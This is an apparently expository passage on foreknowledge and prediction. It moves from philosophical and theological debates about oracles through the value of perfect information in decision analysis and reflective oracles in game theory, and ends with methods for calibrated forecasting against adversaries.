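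The betting argument shows that bets are a poor way to measure your beliefs about your own choices, but you may still have such beliefs. If you have ordered tea every morning for twenty years, you can be fairly sure that you will order it today, even before you have decided.

Hieronymi (2026), in *Prediction and Decision*, argues that you can decide what to do even when you are certain what you will do. She separates whether you will do something, which you answer with evidence, from whether to do it, which you answer with reasons in its favour. Answering the first question doesn't answer the second, so you still have to decide, but she sees no reason why you must forget or doubt the prediction while you do.

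In one of her examples, you are wondering whether to adopt a child. A close friend is confident that you will, and you trust her judgement so completely that you are confident too. You haven't decided yet, because you don't see the reasons the way she expects you to. As you come to see them that way, you can keep believing her prediction, and if anything you become more impressed by how well she knows you.

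Hieronymi thinks people confuse an outcome that is certain with one they can't affect. If you have a genetic condition with a 30% chance of becoming a fatal illness, and nothing you do can change that chance, the outcome is uncertain but there is no point in trying to decide it. With the adoption, you are certain it will happen, but it will happen only if you decide on it. This seems right, and it means that being told with certainty what you will choose doesn't stop you from choosing.

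The oracle's prediction may not help you choose well, though. Your friend's prediction is some evidence that adopting is a good idea, because she bases it on what she knows you care about. An oracle that merely sees you signing the papers gives you no such evidence, since people sign papers they regret.

Hieronymi also discusses predictions that you will do something you think you shouldn't. Professor Procrastinate has a good reason to write a review but knows he will never finish it. He can decline the invitation so that someone else writes it. If an oracle had told him he would never write the review, he would be making good use of its answer by declining, and the answer would still be true.

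Not every use of such a prediction is acceptable. Hieronymi uses the philosopher Stephen White's example of Pierre, who expects to give away a friend's secret sooner or later, so he does it now to impress a popular crowd. He is using his own weakness as an excuse to give in to it. If Pierre told the secret now because telling it later would do his friend much more harm, Hieronymi thinks he could be making the best of a bad situation.

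### Using foreknowledge to make plans

Philosophers of religion have examined whether foreknowledge would help someone make plans. Many believers think God sees the whole future directly, including people's free choices, without fixing those choices in advance. Philosophers call this simple foreknowledge. It doesn't include knowledge of what people would have done in situations that never arise.

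*Divine Providence and Simple Foreknowledge* (Hunt, 1993) begins with a story by the philosopher Richard Taylor about a man named Osmo, who finds a book that correctly describes his whole life. He reads in it that he will die when his plane to Fort Wayne crashes. When he finds himself on that plane, he tries to force it to fly somewhere else, and the struggle causes the crash.

Hunt adds a happier episode, in which Osmo reads that on 8 May he will find a winning lottery ticket at the corner of 7th and Elm on his way to work. He has never walked to work that way, but that day he does, and he finds the ticket and collects $5 million.

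Hunt separates two objections to the idea that foreknowledge could be useful in this way.

- **The metaphysical problem** is that Osmo decides to walk past the corner because he believes the book, the book is right because he finds the ticket, and he finds the ticket because of his decision. Critics say that nothing can depend on itself like this.
- **The doxastic problem** (from the Greek word for belief) is that Osmo already believes he will walk past the corner, so he seems to have nothing left to decide.

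A self-fulfilling prophecy raises the metaphysical problem only when there is a loop, with the prophecy and the predicted event each influencing the other. Stephanie Rennick gives an example without a loop in another paper called *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*. A fortune-teller with no real foreknowledge tells a man that he will be wearing red shoes when he meets his true love, so he wears red shoes every day. His shoes had no influence on her prophecy.

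In Rennick's example of a possible loop, a contestant named Billy is playing a version of Newcomb's problem and has always said he would take both boxes. The predictor looks into the future, sees him take one, and tells him so. Billy reasons that he now knows what he will do, and takes one box. His choice is both a cause and an effect of the predictor telling him. Lewis said there is no answer to where the information in such a loop originally came from. The philosopher Richard Hanley thinks the question is badly formed, because a loop has no starting point.

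Rennick points out that Billy's loop needs no strange coincidences, because Billy is willing to go along with what he hears. Loops like Osmo's crash, in which someone tries to escape a prophecy and brings it about, may need a lot of bad luck.

But even if such loops are possible, Billy can't treat what he heard as advice. If he would have gone along with either announcement, "both" would have been just as accurate as "one". The book in Goldman's library was more helpful. Goldman read in it that he would leave at 3:28, which reminded him of a forgotten appointment at 3:30. The appointment was a good reason to leave, whatever the book predicted.

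### Hunt's defence

Hunt argues that foreknowledge can be useful without any loop. Suppose you foresee that a court will issue a warrant for your arrest on Monday, so you leave the country today. Your decision depends on the warrant, but the warrant doesn't depend on your decision. You needn't foresee that you will leave, so you still have something to decide.

The doxastic problem is harder to avoid for someone who knows everything. A little foreknowledge makes your decisions better informed. But if you can't decide what to do once you know what you will do, then the more of the future you know, the less you have left to decide, and if you knew everything you could decide nothing. Hunt suggests that someone in this position would do best to know some of the future but not all of it. God might know all of it but consult only the useful parts, much as a person can know a fact without thinking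 about it.

In the end Hunt rejects the idea behind the doxastic problem. He imagines Sally, who can't choose between two suitors, Lester and Chester, and decides to toss a coin. A fortune-teller she trusts completely tells her that she will choose Chester. Sally can believe this and still toss the coin. The toss settles her choice, because she would choose Lester if the coin landed the other way.

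A God who knows everything could make decisions in a similar way. Before looking at the future, he could choose a rule for responding to each possible situation, then look to see which situations occur and act accordingly. The philosopher Tomis Kapitan objects that in such examples the real decision is the choice of rule, which comes before the knowledge. Hunt replies that even if you have a rule of taking an umbrella when it rains, you still decide to take one today. For someone making plans, it hardly matters who is right, because either way you can't use the rule until you know about the rain.

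These rules work only if following them doesn't prevent the foreseen event. The rule "if I foresee a warrant, I will leave the country" works because leaving doesn't stop the court from issuing the warrant. But if your rule is "if I foresee a warrant, I will stop the court from issuing it" and you always succeed, you can never foresee a warrant.

### Hasker's replies

William Hasker is an open theist, who thinks God doesn't have complete and certain knowledge of the future. In *Why Simple Foreknowledge Is Still Useless*, Hasker (2009) argues that such knowledge would be useless even if God had it. If God based a decision on his foreknowledge, the foreknowledge would help explain the decision. But if the foreknowledge already included that decision, the decision would have to help explain the foreknowledge. Hasker concludes that God can't base his decisions on a complete view of the future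 that already includes them.

This is a strong objection to consulting the whole future at once, but it doesn't rule out consulting part of it. Dean Zimmerman, another open theist, defended that possibility in 2012. *Et Tu, Zimmerman?* (Hasker 2024) describes Zimmerman's example, in which God tests Adam and Eve at the same moment in distant parts of the Garden of Eden. Before deciding what kind of fruit to offer Eve, God looks ahead to see how Adam responds, and he uses none of his other foreknowledge in the decision. He could instead have looked at Eve's response before deciding about Adam, but he can't base each decision on the other person's response.

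Hasker gives three replies. The first is that it is very hard to keep one event from affecting another. In 1940, calm weather and fog helped Allied troops escape from Dunkirk after the German army surrounded them. If God arranged that weather because he foresaw the encirclement, the weather would also have affected details of the encirclement. Hunt had suggested that God could instead give the German airmen food poisoning by spoiling their sausages. Hasker answers that rotting sausages release gas and heat, which could spread and affect what God foresaw. The only sure way to avoid this is to act where no influence could reach the foreseen event in time, and Hasker considers such cases irrelevant.

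But they do seem relevant. Suppose Adam is on Mars and Eve is on Earth, and God chooses Eve's fruit one minute before both tests. Light takes at least three minutes to travel between the planets, so the choice can't affect how Adam responds, but knowing his response could be useful. Even on Earth, a planner rarely needs every detail to stay the same. If the army would be surrounded with or without a little extra gas in the air, the planner can safely act on the fact that it will be surrounded.

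Hasker next tries to block this by arguing that an event with even a slightly different past would be a different event. God sees the particular encirclement that happens, including everything that led to it, so he already sees his own intervention. Hunt answers that God acts only on the general fact that the troops are surrounded. Hasker thinks this doesn't help, because God learns the general fact by seeing the particular event. Someone with less than perfect vision could avoid this problem. If an oracle answers only "yes" to "will the troops be surrounded?", you learn a fact that would have been the same whether or not you had touched the sausages.

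The reply Hasker considers most important is that God would be like a child who peeks between his fingers while playing hide-and-seek. Even if God ignores most of what he knows, that knowledge exists, so the future is already settled, including whatever he is about to decide. Hasker concludes that God has no open options.

This reply seems to take back what Hasker had granted for the sake of argument, that complete foreknowledge is compatible with people's free will. If people can choose freely even though there is already a fact about what they will choose, it isn't clear why God couldn't. As Hunt points out, knowing that Osmo will walk past the corner shows that he won't stay away, but not that he can't.

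### What you can change

So foreknowledge is most clearly useful when it concerns something that would happen whatever you chose. If the outcome depends on your choice, knowing it may help you, as it helped Osmo find the ticket, but you may also learn only that you are going to make a mistake.

An oracle's answer can be much less useful to someone whose choice could affect the outcome than to someone whose choice could not. Suppose an oracle tells only one person that a bank will fail on Friday. If it tells a depositor with $2,000 there, she can withdraw her money on Thursday, and the withdrawal is too small to cause the failure. If it instead tells the official who decides whether to rescue the bank, the official learns that the bank will fail, but not whether it fails because she does nothing or despite a rescue. She can still warn the hospitals that keep their payroll there, but to decide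 whether to attempt a rescue, she needs to know what would happen if she did.

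## Deciding whether a design argument may assume a perfect oracle

Decision analysts, who help organisations choose under uncertainty, have assumed a perfect oracle since the 1960s without running into paradoxes. They use this hypothetical oracle to work out the most that anyone should pay for information.

### The clairvoyant

The idea goes back to Ronald Howard, who imagined a clairvoyant telling you an uncertain fact before you had to act. *Agent Incentives* (2021) credits him with first defining the value of information, in 1966. In the textbook version, which van Dorp and Mazzuchi present in *Value of Information* (2006), an expert says whether an event will happen and is never wrong.

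Suppose a town can put up a temporary flood barrier for $4 million. There is a 30% chance that the river will rise above its banks this winter. If it does, the flood will cost the town $10 million without the barrier and nothing with it.

| | River rises (30%) | River stays low (70%) | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the barrier | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Don't build it | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Ask the clairvoyant, then decide | 4 | 0 | 1.2 |

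Without the clairvoyant, the town does best by taking the risk, which costs $3 million on average. With her help, it builds only when the river is going to rise, and the average cost falls to 0.3 × $4 million = $1.2 million. Her information is therefore worth $1.8 million. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* calls this gain the expected value of perfect information, and describes it as an upper limit on what is worth spending on any survey or investigation.

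A real forecaster is worth less than a clairvoyant. Suppose one is right 80% of the time, whether or not the river is going to rise. She will warn of a flood in 38% of winters, and the town will build the barrier each time. In another 6% of winters, the river will rise without a warning. The average cost is then 0.38 × 4 + 0.06 × 10 = $2.12 million, so her advice is worth $0.88 million. If she charges $2 million, the town can turn her down without asking how accurate she is, because even a clairvoyant wouldn't be worth that much.

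Perfect information can also be worth nothing. If the barrier cost $12 million, the town wouldn't build it even if it knew the river would rise, so it would have no use for the clairvoyant.

### Which questions the clairvoyant can answer

This calculation involves no paradox because the river will do the same thing whether or not the town builds a barrier. Heckerman and Shachter, in *Decision-Theoretic Foundations for Causal Reasoning*, call such a fact unresponsive to the decision. Formally, a fact is unresponsive if, in every state of the world you consider possible, it is the same for all your options. In practice, you can ask whether the outcome would be the same whatever you chose, and they find that decision makers can answer this comfortably.

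Now suppose the town asks whether its streets will flood, instead of whether the river will rise. It plans to build the barrier if the clairvoyant says yes and to save its money if she says no. If the river is going to rise, a yes is false because the town builds the barrier and the streets stay dry, and a no is false because the town doesn't build it and the streets flood. So she has no true answer in the winters when the town needs her. Heckerman and Shachter explain that you can't observe an outcome before you decide if it responds to your decision, because it is then partly under your control.

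The event itself must stay the same whatever you do, not just its *probability*. In another of their examples, you bet on the toss of a fair coin. Your chance of winning is 50% whichever side you pick, but whether you win still depends on your bet. A clairvoyant who tells you how the coin will land lets you win every time. If she tells you only that you will win, you still don't know which side to bet on.

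The event must also be unaffected by the clairvoyant's answer. If the operator of an upstream dam hears that the river will rise and releases water early to prevent it, the announcement affects the river even though the town's decision doesn't. The test must therefore count telling people the answer as one of the decisions.

Sometimes a decision can affect an event only through one other variable. A doctor's recommendation, for example, may affect a patient's recovery only by affecting whether he takes the treatment. *Pearl Causality and the Value of Control* (Shachter and Heckerman, 2010) calls such an event unresponsive "in worlds limited by" that variable, which means that the decision can't change the event without changing the variable too. Fixing the variable can therefore make an oracle assumption valid again. If the announcement could affect the river only through the dam, and a contract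 fixes how much water the operator releases, the town can go back to using its clairvoyant.

Competitors make the problem worse. *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* points out that rivals may change their behaviour when you gather information, so what you are trying to find out may depend on what you do. A builder might pay to learn a rival's bid for a contract, but if the rival finds out that he has a source, she may bid differently. Free information can't hurt a decision maker who faces only the weather, because she can always ignore it, but it can hurt one who faces competitors, as foresight hurt the driver in Chicken.

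You could also ask the clairvoyant what would happen under each possible choice. Heckerman and Shachter describe a smoker who is deciding whether to quit, and list four possible states of the world: she gets cancer only if she continues, only if she quits, in both cases, or in neither. Her choice doesn't affect which state is real, so a clairvoyant could tell her the state before she decides. But nobody could fully check the answer afterwards, because she can't both quit and continue.

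### Designing for unlimited computing power

Computer scientists use another idealisation, called unbounded analysis. They first work out how a program could solve a problem with unlimited computing power, then ask how a real computer could approximate that solution.

In 1950, Claude Shannon described how a program could play chess perfectly. It would list every legal move, every reply, and so on to the end of every possible game, then work backwards to find the best move for each side. The list is finite because a game can't go on forever without a capture or a pawn move, but it is far too long for any computer. Shannon therefore went on to consider programs that looked only some moves ahead and gave each position a rough score, for example by counting the pieces. Deep Blue became the first computer to beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997, and this required new ideas,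 such as a way to skip lines of play that couldn't affect the choice of move.

The perfect program was useful even though nobody could run it. Shannon's search shows that a machine can arrive at a good move by steps that are all fixed in advance. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe had correctly suspected that a supposed chess automaton had a man inside it, but he was wrong to argue that no machine could play chess. He reasoned that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas no chess move follows necessarily from the position.

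Assuming an oracle that names the best move wouldn't have answered Poe, because it leaves out how anything could find that move. Shannon specified every step of his program, and only the number of steps is unrealistic. So one way to check an idealised design is to try writing it as a program, allowing it unlimited time and memory. If one of the steps is "find out what is going to happen", the argument depends on whether that step can be carried out.

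### Halting oracles

Some idealised programs need a hypercomputer, which Arbital's *Hypercomputer* defines as an imaginary device that answers questions no ordinary computer could settle, however large it was or however long it ran. The best-known example is a halting oracle, which can tell whether any ordinary program will eventually stop. The article describes it as exceptionally unlikely that anyone will find such a device in our universe. Researchers assume one to set up simple relationships between imaginary agents, such as one agent predicting another exactly.

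Nobody could build a halting oracle, but the idea isn't contradictory. An ordinary program either stops or runs forever, and asking the oracle about it can't change which, so the oracle is like a complete table of facts that were already settled.

The table covers only programs that don't consult the oracle. A program that did could look up whether it was going to stop, and then do the opposite. Predicting programs that use a halting oracle requires a second-level oracle, and predicting programs that use that one requires a third. Each oracle is outside the programs it predicts, much like the silent observer outside the world.

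This is a problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. Some of those programs run forever without producing another digit, so the predictor needs a halting oracle to avoid waiting for them. As Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015) explain in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, that oracle can't determine whether machines that use it will halt, so the predictor, which uses it, can't predict itself.

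An oracle of a future that includes its own answers is in the same position, because it would have to be one level above itself. Being impossible to build is therefore a different fault from being incoherent. A halting oracle has only the first fault, since its answers are well defined. An oracle wired to Ismael's box with the two lamps is incoherent because it has no right answer to give, however powerful it is, even though the box itself is easy to build.

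### Whether the oracle removes the problem

Idealised models are often criticised for assuming away what they are meant to explain, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes this criticism of AIXI, a theoretical agent that combines Solomonoff induction with perfect planning. AIXI is outside its environment and exchanges only observations and actions with it. It has to be larger than the environment, and it doesn't usually reason about itself, because it isn't part of what it reasons about. The paper calls such agents dualistic and finds the same assumptions throughout the best current theories of rational action.

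Matching Pennies shows what goes wrong without the separation. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) imagine that both players are deterministic programs with unlimited computing power that know each other's code. As with Holmes and Moriarty, they can't both foresee each other's choice, because the loser would switch. If each tries to find out by running the other's code, both run forever. The assumption that each player can predict the other is therefore impossible to satisfy, and it takes for granted what a theory of such players would have to explain.

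Suppose an engineer wants to know how a machine could safely design a more capable successor. She could assume that the machine simulates its successor exactly and checks everything it will do. But then the machine has to be more powerful than its successor, so her solution doesn't apply to the more capable successor she wanted to understand.

Fallenstein and colleagues accept that a perfect reasoner is unrealistic, but defend it as a first approximation that makes the mathematics manageable. They also think that studying perfect reasoners that are part of their environment could help show which features of real agents come from limited computing power and which come from being part of the world.

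Each side is right about some questions. You can ignore air resistance when you calculate the orbit of the Moon, but not when you design a parachute. The town with the flood barrier wanted to know what information was worth, so it could assume that somebody had it. A city that wants to know whether publishing traffic forecasts will reduce jams can't assume a perfect published forecast, because it doesn't know whether such a forecast exists.

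### An oracle that can be asked about itself

Fallenstein and colleagues kept much of the idealisation without the contradiction. Their reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle. Each question asks whether a given program's chance of printing 1 is greater than a given percentage.

- If the chance is greater, the oracle says yes.
- If the chance is smaller, the oracle says no.
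- If the chance is exactly equal to the percentage, the oracle may answer at random, with any odds.

The oracle makes a fresh random choice each time, even if a program sends the same query twice. In the basic definition, the programs are certain to stop and print 0 or 1.

The third rule handles the program that contradicts its own predictor. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether the program's chance of printing 1 is greater than 50%, then prints 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with chance *x*, the program prints 1 with chance 1 − *x*.

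- If 1 − *x* is more than 50%, the oracle must always say yes. Then *x* is 1 and the program never prints 1, which is a contradiction.
- If 1 − *x* is less than 50%, the oracle must always say no. Then *x* is 0 and the program always prints 1, which is also a contradiction.
- If 1 − *x* is exactly 50%, the oracle may answer at random. It says yes half the time, and the program prints 1 half the time.

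Only the last case is consistent, so every reflective oracle must answer this question by tossing a fair coin. The program still prints the opposite of the answer it receives, but this no longer makes the oracle wrong, because the oracle's answer concerns the program's chances and not which digit it would print.

The oracle has to be vague only at the exact percentage. If you ask whether this program's chance of printing 1 is greater than 49%, the answer is always yes, and if you ask about 51%, it is always no. You can find any program's chance as accurately as you like by repeatedly halving the range, but you can't find it exactly in a finite number of questions. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that this limit prevents a program from learning its exact chance and then defying it.

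The same trick works on the navigation app that made an accurate traffic forecast impossible. The bridge jammed 90% of the time if the app left drivers alone and 10% of the time if it diverted them. Suppose the app asks a reflective oracle whether the chance of a jam is greater than 50%, and diverts drivers if the oracle says yes. If the oracle says yes with chance *x*, the bridge jams with chance

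0.1*x* + 0.9(1 − *x*) = 0.9 − 0.8*x*.

This has to be exactly 50%, so *x* is 50% too. The app diverts drivers on a random half of mornings, and the bridge jams on half of all mornings.

A reflective oracle is much weaker than an oracle that predicts the future with certainty. A driver can't use it to find out whether the bridge will jam today. In this case its answer is a coin toss, so it isn't a forecast, and it matters only because the app acts on it.

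### Why such an oracle exists

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that an oracle can follow these rules for every program at once, even though programs can query the oracle about programs that query it about other programs. Their proof starts with two infinite tables. One lists the oracle's chance of answering yes to each question, and the other lists each program's chance of printing 1. Any such pair of tables can be revised in two ways.

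1. Compare each program's chance with the percentage in each question. Change the oracle's chance of saying yes to 1 if the program's chance is greater and to 0 if it is smaller, and allow any value if the two are equal.
2. Follow each program for one step. If it tosses a coin or consults the oracle, replace its chance of printing 1 with the average over what might happen next.

A pair of tables describes a reflective oracle if it is among its own permitted revisions. So the problem is to find a fixed point, as it was for published forecasts.

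Brouwer's theorem doesn't apply here because the oracle's answers jump from no to yes as a program's chance passes the percentage. Fallenstein and colleagues instead use a version of Kakutani's theorem, which covers rules that permit a set of results rather than one. Each set must be non-empty and free of gaps, and the sets must fit together properly where they meet. In the navigation app's graph, the curve jumped over the diagonal. Letting the oracle answer at random with any probability at the jump amounts to joining the two ends of the curve there with a vertical line, which must cross the diagonal.

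### The link to game theory

A reflective oracle lets a program choose rationally in a world that contains other programs like it. Suppose a program has to pick action 0 or action 1, and rates each outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. It can't simply simulate the results, because the simulation might include another program that is simulating it. Instead, it describes a test program that prints 1 with chance

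½ + ½ × (value of action 1 − value of action 0),

and asks the oracle whether that chance is greater than 50%. In one example, action 0 wins $20 and action 1 wins $15. If $20 counts as 1 and $15 as 0.75, the test program prints 1 with chance 37.5%. The oracle says no, and the program takes the $20.

In Matching Pennies, suppose the second player were more likely to choose heads. The oracle would then always tell the first player to choose heads, so it would always tell the second to choose tails, which contradicts the supposition. Any bias in either player's choice leads to the same kind of contradiction, so each must choose heads exactly half the time, with the randomness coming from the oracle.

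This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own strategy. Holmes and Moriarty's 60% and 40% form a Nash equilibrium of their game. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that players who choose in this way always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium, some reflective oracle makes the players follow it.

The second result means there can be many reflective oracles, and they can disagree. Consider two drivers who meet on a narrow road and will pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle has them both keep left, another has them both keep right, and a third has each of them toss a coin. All three satisfy the rules for a reflective oracle. An argument that assumes a reflective oracle therefore has to work for all of them, unless its author specifies which one is assumed.

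### How close a computer could come

Showing that a reflective oracle exists doesn't show how to find one. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) proves that at least one is limit-computable. This means a program can make a series of guesses that get closer and closer to each of the oracle's answers, but you can never be sure how close they are. You could guess in the same way whether another program will stop, by saying no until you see it stop. Your guess will be right from some point on, but if it is still no after a year, you can't tell whether it will change.

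The program lists all possible questions. At stage *k*, it tries out rough answers to the first *k* questions and runs the programs those questions are about for *k* steps. If this shows that a set of answers breaks the rules, the search program abandons that set and tries another. Otherwise it adds a question and makes the answers more precise. Since a reflective oracle exists, at least one line of search never fails.

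Reflective oracles also allow questions about programs that may never stop. Suppose a program prints 1 with chance 30%, prints 0 with chance 20% and otherwise runs forever. The oracle may treat the program's chance of printing 1 as anything from 30% to 80%, in effect choosing an output for the runs that never stop. So you can't rely on it to reveal whether a program stops. If every reflective oracle did reveal this, a program could calculate the limit-computable oracle's answer about the program itself, without asking for it, and then do the opposite. The program would act without any randomness, so the limit-computable oracle would have no consistent answer.

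Leike and colleagues wanted such an oracle for a problem about learning. A player can learn to predict her opponent if one of the theories she starts with is right, a condition game theorists call a "grain of truth". But her opponent is learning about her too, and his best strategy may not be one she has considered.

In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, suppose each player expects the other to cooperate until some fixed round, or until someone betrays, and to betray from then on. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is another of the same kind, so the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth. If they also consider copying the other player's last move, the best reply may no longer be among the strategies they consider.

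Leike and colleagues solve this by letting players consider every strategy that a program with a reflective oracle could follow, a set that includes the best replies. They also prove that players come close to a Nash equilibrium even if they don't know the rules of the game at first, as long as they experiment enough. Each player experiments by repeatedly picking a theory at random, favouring the more credible ones, and acting for a while as if it were true.

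### Extensions since 2025

Wyeth and colleagues extend reflective oracles to programs with more than two possible outputs. They also fix the 2016 solution, which did not fully handle players who always choose what looks best to them instead of experimenting. They then build an agent that has consistent beliefs about its own future choices.

Wyeth and colleagues acknowledge that their weakest assumption is that all the players use the same reflective oracle, and they find it hard to see how anyone could justify it. Without it, two drivers can each follow a faultless oracle and still crash, because one oracle has everyone keep left and the other has everyone keep right. They think the assumption makes more sense for a single agent predicting itself, and perhaps for members of a common culture.

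Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, use reflective oracles for agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent treats its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will choose. If two identical copies play the Prisoner's Dilemma, each expects the other to make the same choice, so both cooperate. The players that Fallenstein and colleagues describe compare only what their actions would cause, so they would betray each other. A reflective oracle therefore doesn't settle the argument between causal and evidential decision theory, and anyone who assumes such an oracle still has to say how the agents choose.

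The newest extension deals with patterns in only part of the data. Suppose every second digit in a sequence repeats the digit before it, and the other digits follow no rule that a program could find. Ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this repetition. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves that a version with a reflective oracle always learns it.

The proof compares the predictor with a rival that copies its forecasts for the unpredictable digits and applies the rule to the rest. The predictor's theories include programs that use its own forecasts, so this rival is already among them. The predictor's total score can therefore fall behind the rival's by only a limited amount, which depends on the length of the rule's description. If the predictor kept treating the repeated digits as uncertain, it would fall behind without limit.

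Kusum also proves that this predictor is well calibrated in the long run on every sequence. If it often gives a chance between 60% and 70% that the next digit is 1, the proportion of 1s among those digits ends up in that range or as close to it as you like. (Forecasts near the ends of the range count for less.) This holds even if an opponent sees each forecast and always picks the digit that the predictor considers less likely. The forecasts then settle towards 50%, which is also the probability that a reflective oracle must give for the contradictory program.

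Nobody can run these predictors, and we can't tell from their limit-computability how long a good approximation would take. The mathematics supports only the claim that a world can contain perfect predictors of chances without contradiction, as long as the predictors are allowed to answer some questions at random.

### A checklist

Before you assume an oracle in a design argument, ask these questions.

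1. Is the question precise enough that everyone would agree afterwards whether the answer was right? "Will the town flood?" isn't, until you say where you will measure the water and how deep it has to be.
2. Would the event turn out the same whatever you decided, and whoever heard the answer? If so, you can assume a clairvoyant.
3. If not, could you ask about something earlier that doesn't respond, such as the river instead of the streets?
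4. If you can't, is there an answer that stays true once people have heard it? If there is none, let the oracle give probabilities, or drop it. If there are several, say which one it gives and why.
5. Does the argument need the oracle to exist, or does it only need a limit on what a real forecaster could achieve? If the oracle has to exist, say how it gets its information in time, and what it can't predict.
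6. Is the oracle doing the job that your design is supposed to explain?
7. Would the conclusion survive a few mistakes? If the town's clairvoyant were right only 99% of the time, the average cost would rise from $1.2 million to about $1.25 million, so it should still consult her. A railway that took the brakes off its trains because an oracle could foresee every obstacle would need her to be right every time.

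## Replacing certainty with calibrated probabilities

A reflective oracle gives consistent answers about a world that reacts to it, but nobody can run one. Forecasters can get a weaker guarantee from methods that run on a laptop and use only the record of past forecasts and outcomes. These methods keep forecasts calibrated, in a slightly loosened sense, even if the forecaster doesn't know how the world reacts to her forecasts or if an opponent chooses the outcomes to make her look bad.

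### An opponent who waits for the forecast

Strict calibration is impossible against an opponent who hears each forecast before acting. In the standard example, given by the statistician Philip Dawid in 1985, the opponent makes the event happen whenever the forecast is below 50% and prevents it otherwise. One way to measure calibration is to group the days that had the same forecast, find the gap between that forecast and how often the event happened, and average the gaps over all the days. Against this opponent, the average gap is at least 50 percentage points, whatever the forecaster does.

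Foster and Hart (2018), in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics*, point out that if the forecaster follows a fixed rule, an opponent who knows the rule and the past record can calculate the next forecast and act on it without hearing it.

Dawid showed in 1982 that a forecaster who starts with coherent beliefs about the weather, and updates them by the rules of probability, must be certain that she will be calibrated in the long run. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no starting beliefs can guarantee calibration for every possible sequence of weather. Oakes used an opponent who changes only the odds of rain in response to the forecast. Suppose that a forecast of *x* makes the true chance of rain *x* + ½ when *x* is at most 50%, and 1 − *x* when it is higher. A forecast of 30% then produces rain 80% of the time, and a forecast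 of 70% produces it 30% of the time. No forecast equals the chance it produces, yet the forecaster is still certain that she will be calibrated.

### Randomising the forecast

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) showed that a forecaster can escape this trap by randomising. The opponent may know her method and every past forecast and outcome, but must act without knowing today's random draw. She can be almost sure of being calibrated in the long run, whatever the opponent does.

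She doesn't have to randomise much. *A Proof of Calibration Via Blackwell's Approachability Theorem* (Foster, 1999) gives a method that randomises only between two very close forecasts. In the bridge example, the radio station could apply such a method by keeping a tally for each whole percentage of the number of jams on mornings when it gave that forecast, minus the number the forecast implied.

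1. If some percentage has a tally of zero, the station announces it.
2. Otherwise, the tally for 0% is positive and the tally for 100% is negative, so two neighbouring percentages must have tallies of opposite sign, with the positive one lower down. The station picks one of these two at random, favouring the one whose tally is closer to zero.

Suppose the tally is +6 at 50% and −3 at 51%. The station announces 50% with probability 1/3 and 51% with probability 2/3. If the bridge jams, either the 50% tally moves further from zero or the 51% tally moves closer to it, and on average the two effects almost cancel. If the bridge stays clear, the effects are reversed and again almost cancel. An opponent who doesn't know which figure the station drew therefore can't push the tallies steadily away from zero. They still drift at random, but they grow much more slowly than the number of mornings, so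 the average error shrinks.

The navigation app makes forecasting harder, because it reads the figure the station actually announces and diverts drivers if that figure is 50% or more. If the station tosses a coin each morning to choose between announcing 49% and 51%, the bridge jams on 90% of the "49%" mornings and 10% of the "51%" mornings, so each figure is badly wrong on its own. Together, though, the forecasts average 50% and the bridge jams half the time, so the station passes any calibration test that treats 49% and 51% as the same forecast.

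### Treating nearby forecasts alike

Strict calibration is arguably too sensitive to tiny differences between forecasts. In an example from Foster and Hart, a forecaster announces a 30.01% chance of rain on 200 days, 10 of which are rainy, and a 29.99% chance on another 100 days, 80 of which are rainy. Judged separately, both forecasts are badly calibrated. But nobody plans differently for 29.99% and 30.01%, and it rained on 90 of the 300 days, which is exactly 30%.

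Foster and Hart therefore define smooth calibration, which averages each forecast's errors with those of nearby forecasts and gives closer forecasts more weight. A forecaster can achieve it without randomising, even if the opponent hears every forecast first. Against Dawid's opponent, she can announce 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. The event then happens every second day, which matches her forecasts of about 50%. Foster and Hart prove that some fixed rule that uses only a limited number of recent days works against every opponent.

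If the audience always reacts in the same way and the reaction function has no jumps, most forecasts from such a rule end up close to a fixed point. This also solves a problem that the 1954 theorems left open. On the bridge where drivers react gradually, the station would end up announcing about 56% on most mornings without knowing anything about the drivers.

*Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) also loosens the standard, by letting the forecaster announce a narrow range, such as 49% to 51%. The judge then uses whichever end is closer to what happened. This allows the forecaster to be calibrated without randomising, and her calibration error shrinks faster than under the usual randomised methods.

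### Forecasting by correcting past errors

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) gives a simple way to construct such forecasts. It imagines a sceptic who bets against the forecaster every day. Before hearing the forecast, the sceptic says how much he would stake at each possible forecast *p*. A positive stake *S*(*p*) is a bet that the event will happen, and a negative stake is a bet that it won't. He gains *S*(*p*)(1 − *p*) if the event happens and −*S*(*p*)*p* if it doesn't. The forecaster then picks a forecast at which the sceptic can't gain whether or not the event happens.

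- If he would bet on the event at every forecast, she announces 100%. He loses if the event doesn't happen and gains nothing if it does.
- If he would bet against it at every forecast, she announces 0%.
- Otherwise, his stake is zero at some forecast in between, and she announces that one.

This works as long as the sceptic's stake varies continuously with the forecast. It needs no assumption about the event, which may be random or under an opponent's control.

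A test of the forecaster's record can be turned into a betting strategy. For example, if jams have followed more than 30% of the forecasts that gave a 30% chance of one, the sceptic can bet on a jam the next time the forecast is 30%. If he never makes money, the forecasts pass the test.

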